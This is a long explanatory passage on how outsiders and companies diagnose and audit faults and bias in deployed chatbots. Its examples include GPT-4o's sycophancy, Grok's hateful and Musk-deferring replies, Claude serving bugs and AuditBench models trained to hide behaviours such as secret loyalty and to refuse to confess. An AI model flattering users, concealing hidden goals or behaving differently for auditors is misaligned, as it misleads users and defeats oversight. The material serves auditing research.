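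A company could therefore try a repair on a smaller model first. It should use the same kind of training, because the side effects of reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those of training on examples. If the repair reduces the bias, the company should also check, as a control, that retraining on something unrelated doesn't reduce it just as much. Hunter and colleagues found that models changed in some characteristic ways whichever trait the training targeted. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single side effect.

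### GPT-4o and changes that looked harmless separately

The goblins had one main source, but a fault can also arise only when several changes are combined. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

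A made-up example shows why such a fault is hard to trace:

| Changes included | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Any one of the three | 6% |
| Any two | 8% |
| All three | 20% |

Tested separately, each change adds one percentage point, so the team would expect a rate of about 8% with all three. The actual rate is 20%. After the release, removing any one of the changes cuts the rate from 20% to 8%. An engineer who removed only the thumbs-up reward might conclude that it caused the fault, and colleagues who removed only the memory change would be just as sure that memory was the cause.

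The engineers would have to test all eight combinations of the three changes to separate their effects completely. With ten changes, there would be 1,024 combinations. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and didn't report tests with individual changes removed. It returned to the earlier version of GPT-4o, which gave more balanced answers. This is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

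OpenAI responded first by editing the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which reduced much of the harm before the full rollback began on Monday. A prompt edit can reduce a fault that came from training, so its success doesn't show that the old prompt caused the fault.

### Faults in running the model

A sound model with sound instructions can still give bad answers if the software or hardware that runs it has a fault. Claude had three such faults in August and September 2025, including the routing error and the stray Thai and Chinese characters mentioned earlier. Anthropic eventually separated them by model, date and symptom:

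| Fault | Models affected | Period | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; Anthropic deployed the main fix on September 4 | Generally worse answers |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | August 25–28 | Characters from another script, or obvious errors in code |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | The same |
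| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August; Anthropic undid the change for Haiku on September 4 and for Opus on September 12 | The most probable word sometimes missing from the choices |

A customer using Sonnet 4 on August 30 could have encountered all three faults. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouting peaked at 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 overall, but at only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service. The corrupted output didn't occur on other companies' platforms. Such differences suggest a fault in the serving systems rather than the model, since the same model runs on all these platforms.

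The compiler bug reached customers after Anthropic removed an earlier workaround. A compiler translates program code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote this part of the software and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words.

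The deeper bug was also hard to reproduce. It depended on which operations had run just before and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. The engineers finally reduced it to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. This is strong evidence that the hardware or its compiler caused the fault, because nothing else differed. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too. This was sensible for customers, but it means nobody knows whether the bug had affected Sonnet 4.

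Sometimes no single cause explains the complaints. In autumn 2025, users reported that OpenAI's Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo with the Codex team, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. To reduce the number of possible causes, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on for some users. It also built statistical models of whether users kept coming back, using software version, operating system, hardware, time of day and subscription type.

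Such models show only associations, since customers with older software may differ in other ways, so the team also ran tests on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and the team took them out of service. Other tests ruled out web search and two months of prompt changes as causes.

The engineers also found a bug that sometimes made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer. The bug, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions, was in software that restricts the form of the model's output. Anthropic's customers had seen almost the same symptom two months earlier, but it had a different cause, so an engineer who assumed the causes were the same would have looked in the wrong place.

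Part of the decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. Tests confirmed that performance falls as these summaries accumulate, and a growing share of sessions used them. Average results could get worse even if the software stayed the same. An engineer would find this by splitting the results by the number of summaries, but would miss it by looking only for a recent change in the software.

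### Grok's changed instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies on X. Even a question about why business software is hard to replace could trigger them, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change, which it said was made at about 3:15 that morning and included instructions for Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

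The explanation fits the evidence, since the fault appeared suddenly and the replies were coherent but had the same subject whatever the user asked. A server fault would more likely garble text or make answers generally worse. But VentureBeat notes that xAI didn't reveal exactly what had changed, who had changed it or how the change had got past the approval process. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

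When users asked Grok what caused the fault, it answered that a "rogue employee" was responsible. An auditor can't use this answer as evidence of the cause, because a chatbot can't normally inspect the company's records of who changed what, and the answer could have been an embellished version of xAI's public statement.

xAI gave more detail in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler. Its full statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, dates the fault to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. An update to other code had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The company disabled Grok on X about 16 hours later. By removing and testing parts of the added text, it identified three harmful lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also quotes. They told Grok not to be afraid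 of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread. The company deleted the added instructions, then replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the replies to confirm the problem was gone. It also said no other service using its models was affected. If the company ran these tests as described, they are good evidence that the instructions were a necessary part of the cause.

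The three lines don't rule out the model as a cause, though. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews, and another model given the same lines might not have repeated the hateful posts. xAI could test this by giving the same instructions and threads to several models. If only Grok produced antisemitic replies, both its training and the instructions would be part of the cause.

xAI had also made another relevant change a few days earlier. Over the July 4 weekend it had updated Grok's public instructions to say that the bot should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. After the racist replies, it reversed its prompt changes. An outsider can't tell which instructions mattered if several disappear at about the same time. xAI could have tested four versions of the prompt on the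 same threads, with both sets of instructions, only the old ones, only the new one, and neither. Its statement doesn't mention such a comparison.

The fault also left traces on the web, where Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" became a meme. When people later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes found the meme, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Deleting the instructions couldn't remove the meme from search results.

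### Why the checks missed these faults

OpenAI ran several checks before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o, including an *A/B test*. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares their reactions. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped make the model sycophantic. If people like flattery, a more flattering model gets better ratings both in training and in the test.

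OpenAI's other automated tests looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the other figures look good.

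Mentions of goblins didn't visibly lower any test score. A single mention is harmless, so a grader who reads one answer at a time has no reason to mark it down. The habit shows up only when someone counts words across many answers.

Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 were hard to see in averages. Suppose requests sent to the wrong server get good answers 70% of the time instead of 90%. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall share of good answers falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and if 16% do, it falls by 3.2 points. A test of 500 questions has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so it would miss the first drop and barely detect the second. A larger sample won't help if the test doesn't go through the faulty routing, so Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

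Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's tests missed some of the damage. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, particularly when customers hadn't submitted them as feedback. Complaints spiked on August 29, the day a change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody immediately connected the two because the change was routine.

Claude Code's idle-session bug of spring 2026 passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, according to Anthropic. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the software displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It then promised that more of its staff would use exactly the version customers get. OpenAI had moved all its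 employees to the customers' setup during the Codex investigation.

The instruction to keep Claude Code's replies short had passed several weeks of testing before its release. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

In May, someone at xAI bypassed the review of prompt changes, so better test questions wouldn't have helped. It is less clear why testing missed the July fault. xAI said it tests each new model with Grok's prompt and tools before connecting it to X. But the July fault came from an update to other code, and the company didn't say whether such updates go through the same tests. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, US lawmakers asked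 whether xAI had followed a different process for the May and July updates, and whether its evaluations before either one had shown warning signs.

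## What can be learned without inside access, and what cannot

Outsiders can see the service's answers, whatever the app displays alongside them, and whatever the company publishes. Unlike the company's engineers, they can't replay a conversation with one layer of the service switched off. The evidence they have is sometimes enough to find the cause of a fault, and often enough to rule out some causes.

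### Clues that come with an answer

The tenant who reads "30 days" when the right answer is 21 can check the link below the answer. If the linked page describes the law of her old state, the service probably searched for the wrong place. If it gives 21 days for her new state, the search worked and the model misread or ignored the page. If it gives 30 days for her new state, the page itself is wrong, and other services that rely on it will probably make the same mistake. An auditor who sorts 50 wrong answers this way learns whether to suspect the search, the model or the source pages, though the model may also have used pages that it didn't cite.

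When and where a fault appears can also help identify its cause. If wrong deadlines became common on the day the company announced a new model, the model may well be the cause. If they appear in the app but not through the API, the cause is more likely to be in the layers that only the app has. Some companies also publish their system prompts. xAI posts Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub, which keeps a dated record of changes, so an auditor can check whether a new instruction would explain a new fault.

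Such clues rarely establish the cause. The Stanford study *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* notes that outsiders can't tell whether a shift in behaviour comes from a new model, revised instructions, some other component or a combination of these.

### How users found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, before giving its own. This surprised some experts, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. The programmer Simon Willison then investigated with nothing more than a customer's account, as Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes.

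He first reproduced the behaviour. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. The app showed a summary of the model's reasoning along with its searches. Grok had searched the web for Musk's stance and then X for his posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

The simplest explanation was an instruction to follow Musk's views, so Willison asked Grok for its system prompt. The text it gave him included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but neither that text nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk. The prompt also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to users who asked, which made a hidden instruction less likely.

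When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the two sides' arguments despite the one-word limit. Another user had asked the original question and seen Grok search for its own earlier statements before answering "Palestine". Both results suggested that the searches were related to being asked for a personal opinion.

Grok also searched for Musk's views when people asked about abortion, free speech and immigration, but not when they asked for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

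Willison guessed that Grok relied on Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. On July 15 xAI gave almost the same explanation. It added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Because xAI publishes its prompts, Willison could link to the exact change.

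Willison could discover this because the app showed its searches. A search for Musk's posts is better evidence than a model's account of its own reasons, because the search is something the software did. If the app had hidden the searches, Willison would have seen only the word "Israel", which could have many explanations.

His evidence came from a handful of chats, so it can't show how often Grok searched for Musk's views. An auditor could measure that by asking 100 controversial questions in both wordings and counting the searches. The cause is less certain than the behaviour, because xAI's new instruction could suppress the behaviour whatever had caused it. The same is true of OpenAI's prompt edit for GPT-4o.

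### Testing whether the model has changed

When a chatbot answers wrongly one day and correctly the next, an outsider may want to know whether the company has replaced the model. Asking the model for its name helps little, since it may just repeat the name given in its system prompt. A statistical test instead compares the text the chatbot writes on different days.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers offer models through an API. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted reference copy of the model. Software then counts how many positions in two answers contain the same word or piece of a word. It calculates the average for pairs of reference answers ($s_{RR}$), pairs of endpoint answers ($s_{EE}$) and mixed pairs ($s_{RE}$). In its simplest form, the distance between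 the two sources is

$$d = s_{RR} + s_{EE} - 2s_{RE}$$

If two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, and two answers from different sources match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The distance should be close to zero if both sources run the same model. To check whether chance could explain the result, the software shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

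In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a model that had been compressed to save money or altered to leave a hidden mark in its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. A test at the 5% level would flag only one or two of 31 by chance.

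Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release reference copies of their main models, but an auditor can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, using the probabilities that some endpoints report for each possible next word. They sent the single letter "x" every hour and checked whether the average probabilities had shifted. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

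Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for a total of more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level of variation, so few of the 37 are likely to be false alarms. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints changed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

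Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to many providers, report these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do without them by finding prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first word. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to its minimum. On most prompts, the model then always begins with the same word. When two words are tied, it might begin with "The" half the time and "A" the other half, and even a tiny change to the model can make it favor one of them.

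The auditor sends five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model would begin all three answers to a prompt with the same word a quarter of the time, and would do so for all five prompts in about one in 1,000 checks.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the researchers found 8 lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion. The test had detected this change, but the researchers learned what it was from the changelog. Two other changes may be related to an earlier entry in the same changelog, and the remaining five have no known cause.

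A test this sensitive also detects changes that hardly matter to a customer, such as new chips or a revised compiler. An auditor who only wants to check whether an endpoint runs the advertised model needs a test that small differences don't affect. *KBF* (2026) compares which facts the endpoint and the official service can and can't state correctly, including facts that both consistently get wrong. It is meant to give the same verdict even if the system prompt or the temperature differs.

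Auditors who buy cheap access from resellers may not be testing the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The services often behaved differently from the official APIs, and some endpoints seemed to run a different model from the one advertised. An auditor using such a service might blame the wrong company. A substitution can also be innocent. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider might send requests to another version of a model when the usual one is overloaded.

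The newest work needs fewer queries because it chooses prompts adaptively. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), a program bets that an endpoint's answers will differ from those of a local copy of the advertised model, much as an auditor can bet that refunds will be unequal. The program learned to ask for a colour more often, because substitute models differed most in the colours they named. It needed up to 61% fewer queries than with randomly chosen prompts.

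Most of this applies to APIs, not to the apps that customers use. A chatbot app doesn't normally let users set the temperature or see the model's probabilities. An auditor can still compare the app's responses over time, but a new line in the system prompt could change them as much as a new model would. Web search would have to be off, or a change in the news could look like a change in the model.

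### Two causes that produce the same answers

An outside auditor can't tell some causes of bias apart, however many questions they ask. Suppose two shops have refund assistants that approve fewer claims in Spanish. In shop A, the model itself is biased. In shop B, the model treats both languages equally, but a fraud filter then blocks a random 20% of the Spanish claims the model approves.

| | Shop A, English | Shop A, Spanish | Shop B, English | Shop B, Spanish |
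|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims the model approves | 90% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| Invalid claims the model approves | 10% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Approvals the filter blocks | – | – | 0% | 20% |
| **Valid claims refunded** | 90% | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| **Invalid claims refunded** | 10% | 8% | 10% | 8% |

Both assistants refuse in the same words and decide each claim afresh. Every claim therefore has the same chance of a refund in either shop, and so does every possible series of results $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

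$$P_A(y_1, \dots, y_n) = P_B(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

An auditor who begins by thinking the two explanations equally likely will still think so after a million claims. With more claims, the auditor could measure the 18-percentage-point gap more precisely but would learn nothing about its cause. Statisticians say the cause is *not identifiable* from these results.

The difference affects the repair. Shop B has to fix or remove one filter, because retraining its model would not close the gap. Shop A has no filter to fix and might need to retrain its model.

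An outsider can tell the two shops apart only with a different kind of evidence. If the same model is available through an API without the filter, valid Spanish claims sent there would succeed 72% of the time in shop A and 90% in shop B. If the filter also covers the API, the outsider can't tell which shop is which, but an engineer could by reading a few dozen logged refusals.

Willison could learn more about Grok because he could see the searches it ran before answering. If xAI had hidden both the searches and the system prompt, either a secret instruction to consult Musk's views or a habit learned in training could have produced the same answers.

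### Customers and versions that the audit misses

An auditor can also miss a fault by never asking the right question as the right kind of customer. Some faults are too rare to turn up in a sample of ordinary size, and others are common, but only within a small group of customers. If a chatbot is available in 10 languages and 50 states, at three subscription levels and on two kinds of phone, there are 3,000 combinations to test. An auditor who wanted 100 answers for each would need 300,000, even before accounting for the chatbot's memory, which can differ for every customer.

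If the chatbot gets deadlines wrong only for Spanish-speaking subscribers whose saved chatbot memory still contains an old address, the company could start from its complaints and check the logs for what those customers have in common. An outsider would have to think of that combination before testing for it.

The service may also change after the audit. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at a steady rate, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of changing within three months of an audit. Most of the endpoints served openly available models run by hosting companies, so the figure doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude. System prompts can change within days. xAI changed Grok's within four days of Willison publishing his findings, so anyone who tried to repeat his test after that was testing a different service.

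An auditor can use a cheap daily check of the API to decide when to repeat the full audit. But this check may miss changes to an app's prompt, memory or search, so the auditor should also submit some questions through the app at fixed intervals.

### Changing the model's internal values

In a matched test for gender or race bias, the auditor has to choose words that express the difference. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead changed the model's internal activations and found signs of bias that ordinary tests had mostly missed.

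A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A *steering vector* is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. To find one for gender, the researchers gave the model sentences full of feminine or masculine stereotypes and measured how the numbers differed between the two groups.

They then gave the model 1,000 loan applicants' profiles with the gender left out and asked whether each was a good or bad credit risk. If $h$ stands for the model's internal values partway through this task, the researchers replaced them with

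$$h' = h - g + \lambda v$$

Here $g$ is the part of $h$ that already points in the gender direction, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The text of the application stays the same, so a model that ignores gender should give the same verdict for every $\lambda$. The researchers measured bias as the slope of the line relating verdicts to $\lambda$.

For comparison, they ran two tests from outside. In one, they stated the applicant's gender in the profile. In the other, they left it out and added a first name that US parents give almost exclusively to girls or to boys. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the model was to rate men than women as bad risks.

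| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

For Llama 3.1, stating the gender revealed almost no bias, but steering revealed a substantial bias against men. Better-chosen names exposed most of this bias without inside access, but the gap fell to 1.3 points when the researchers also included names for which up to about 10% of bearers were of the other sex. For Qwen2.5, all three methods gave similar results.

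The steering figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. They measure the effect of moving $\lambda$ by 1, for instance from neutral to fully feminine, and the researchers had to decide how large a change in the internal values counts as 1. A different scale would give a different number, so the direction of the bias is more reliable than its size.

The problem of scale is worse in the second task, where the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based on one quoted sentence. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of standard American English. Steering towards the model's concept of a Black person raised its conviction rate by 19.7 points, but a second steering vector, derived from other texts, raised it by only 4.6 points.

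Outside tests of the same task also gave conflicting results. When the researchers stated the defendant's race instead of using dialect, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. The other three models also favoured Black defendants, by 6 to 14 points. An auditor using only dialect would have concluded that most of the models had little racial bias, while one using only race labels would have found a large bias in favour of Black defendants. Both steering vectors gave the same direction for every model's convictions, which is evidence for the method.

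Steering doesn't find bias in every task. On university admissions and medical questions, most of the models showed gaps of less than 1 point with either approach. The study tested small, openly available models on invented decisions, and the researchers varied how strongly a name suggested a gender only in the credit task. Steering also shows what would happen if the model's internal values changed, and some of those changes may be larger than any real application would cause. The name test matters because it confirms the bias with text that a bank might receive.

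### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes five weaknesses of tests that use only inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can't examine parts of the system separately. A system may pass a test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. Explanations obtained from outside are often wrong. The results also give developers little help in fixing problems.

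Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist whose company audits algorithms, defends auditing without inside access in her mathbabe post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She accepts that outside tests can't locate a fault or explain how to repair it, but she considers that the engineers' job. In her view, an auditor's job is to decide whether people are being treated badly. If the same person did both, they would have an incentive to report problems they could be paid to fix. O'Neil also doesn't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and she thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

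Her answer about the number of inputs depends on better access than most outsiders have. Instead of inventing test cases, she uses all the historical records she can get of how a system treated real people, either from companies that hire her or from regulators that demand the records. Casper and colleagues use "black-box" for an auditor who can only send queries, so access to a company's records goes beyond what they mean by the term, and the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. With 400,000 credit decisions, a regulator can measure unequal approval rates without looking inside the model, but a consumer group with five chatbot accounts has no comparable data.

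The steering study partly supports both sides. It confirms that a model can look fair in an ordinary test and still depend on gender, as Casper and colleagues warned. But the results with names showed that a better outside test could reveal much of this dependence, which fits O'Neil's case for using several tests.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

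With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many passages, and the agent studied how the model under investigation continued them. Tools that read or changed the model's internal values helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. One of these, meant to steer the model towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

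This weakens the idea that looking inside a model always reveals more. But the best tool required the model to continue raw text outside any conversation, and the next two had it write the user's side of a chat or continue an answer someone else had begun. Consumer apps don't normally offer such controls. Even the ordinary chat in this experiment let the agent write the system prompt, so someone using only the app would probably have done worse. The results also depend on the agent's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use a tool or to recognise the evidence the tool produced, so a more skilled agent might get better results from white-box tools.

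The best tool failed in 42% of attempts, even though every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent was looking for one. An auditor who finds nothing after a similar search shouldn't claim that a model has no hidden faults.

O'Neil is right about claims such as "Spanish-speaking customers get fewer refunds". A good sample of real decisions or a careful matched test can establish them without knowledge of the model. It also makes sense for the company to find the cause, since its engineers can test one layer at a time. Her argument is weaker when a regulator has to decide whether a proposed repair will work. Retraining shop B's model might look like a serious response, and only the logs would show that the filter caused the problem.

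Her condition that a system must pass *consistently* is also demanding for a service that may change at any time. A single audit can't show consistency, and repeated tests can show it only if the auditor gets the same service as any other customer.

### If a service treats auditors differently

A company might give auditors better answers than it gives customers, or behave well during an audit and change the system afterwards. Researchers have studied theoretically how much an auditor could still be sure of in the worst case.

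*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that may replace its model after an audit. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, because the auditor could ask them again, but it may answer any other question differently. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, the answers the auditor has seen place no limit on the rest, and the researchers proved that no way of choosing questions then protects the auditor better than random sampling.

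Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how large a gap between two groups such a company could create. Suppose a service decides 1,000 claims in English and 1,000 in Spanish, and approves half of each. There are 1,000 decisions whose reversal would favour English speakers, namely 500 English refusals and 500 Spanish approvals. If the auditor checks 200 decisions and all of them happen to be of this kind, 800 remain. The company could still create a gap of

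$$\frac{1{,}000 - 200}{1{,}000} = 80 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the auditor chose the 200 at random, only about 100 would be of this kind, and the possible gap would be 90 points. Checking more decisions reduces the possible gap, but an auditor can't check every question people might ask a chatbot.

These figures apply to a company that can freely change individual decisions. In experiments with ordinary statistical models and small neural networks, Verma and colleagues found that the possible gaps were smaller than in the worst case, because changing one decision in such models affects others. The theory shows what an audit can't rule out, but it doesn't estimate how many companies behave this way.

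Auditors have some protection against a company that manipulates its service's answers if they have independent knowledge of what those answers should look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows how an auditor can use such knowledge to detect manipulation. This works better if the auditor keeps the knowledge private.

Another protection is to compare the answers given to auditors with those given to ordinary customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* cites a comparison of TikTok's official API with its public interface during the 2024 European elections, which found discrepancies that auditors could not have seen through the API alone. Chatbots often answer differently through an API and an app without anyone intending it, so a discrepancy alone doesn't prove deception. The auditor has to show that the difference is larger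 than usual or consistently makes the company look better.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a company calculated a fairness score correctly from a particular model, but they don't show that an auditor's reported figures match the service's actual answers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who secretly works with the company and reports false results. It proposes having several auditors test the same service over many rounds, so that the honest ones can check each new report against earlier ones.

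## Audits with inside access

An auditor can get internal records, such as the logs of shop B's fraud filter, under a law, a court settlement or a contract with the company. But the company usually retrieves the records itself, and its choices can change the result even if nobody means to mislead.

### What inside records can establish

Suppose an auditor asks the maker of the tenant chatbot for last month's Spanish conversations about deposits. Of the 10,000 conversations, 1,000 contained a wrong deadline. To protect privacy, the company leaves out the 2,000 in which the chatbot used a saved address. Old addresses cause many of the errors, and the omitted conversations contained 500 of the wrong deadlines. The auditor therefore finds 500 errors in the remaining 8,000 conversations, a rate of 6.25%, when the true rate is 10%.

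It is safer to ask for a list of all the conversation numbers, draw a random sample from it, and make the company account for every conversation it withholds. If the company supplies 800 of 1,000 sampled conversations and 50 of those have errors, the error rate for the whole sample is between 5% and 25%, depending on how many of the missing 200 have errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

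Change records let the auditor see what the company changed around the time a fault began, as long as the records are complete. In May 2025 someone at xAI bypassed the review of prompt changes, so a list of reviewed changes would have omitted the change that person made. The auditor should compare the list with the settings actually running.

With test versions, the auditor can switch off one layer, such as shop B's filter, and see whether the gap closes. The company might supply a version that differs from the one customers use, perhaps only because it is newer, so the auditor should also send some of the same questions from ordinary accounts.

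Staff can explain why the company made a change and describe tests it never published. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes interview questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. The researchers tried their method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The method rates both how an organisation built a system and how well the system works, but doesn't try to prove that a good process causes good results. The auditor should choose whom to interview, since a company could otherwise offer only employees likely to give reassuring answers.

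Even the company itself lacks some of the data an audit needs. A chatbot's logs show what language a customer used but usually not the customer's race. Many employers don't record the race and gender of job applicants either, which hampers the bias audits New York City requires, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

### OpenAI's test of names in real chats

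OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT's answers depended on the user's name, a measurement that no outsider could have made. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats, for instance because its memory had stored one.

The researchers took the opening messages of about 1.1 million real chats by paying customers. They had the models answer these messages again as if the user had a different name. Each name was typical of women or men and of one of four racial groups. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being told which name went with which answer. For gender, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

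Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One message asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, a woman will get education and a man engineering in 25% of pairs. The reverse will happen in another 25%. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the forward rate:

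$$H = h_F - h_R$$

In this example, $H$ is zero. For gender, the net rate in random chats was below 0.1% for the newer models. At a rate of 0.1%, an outsider would need about 3,000 random pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and far more to measure the rate. Sorting the chats into 66 tasks showed where the stereotypes were concentrated. When users asked for a story, the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

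They could also test versions that OpenAI had never released. Before reinforcement learning, the models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large as in the final versions.

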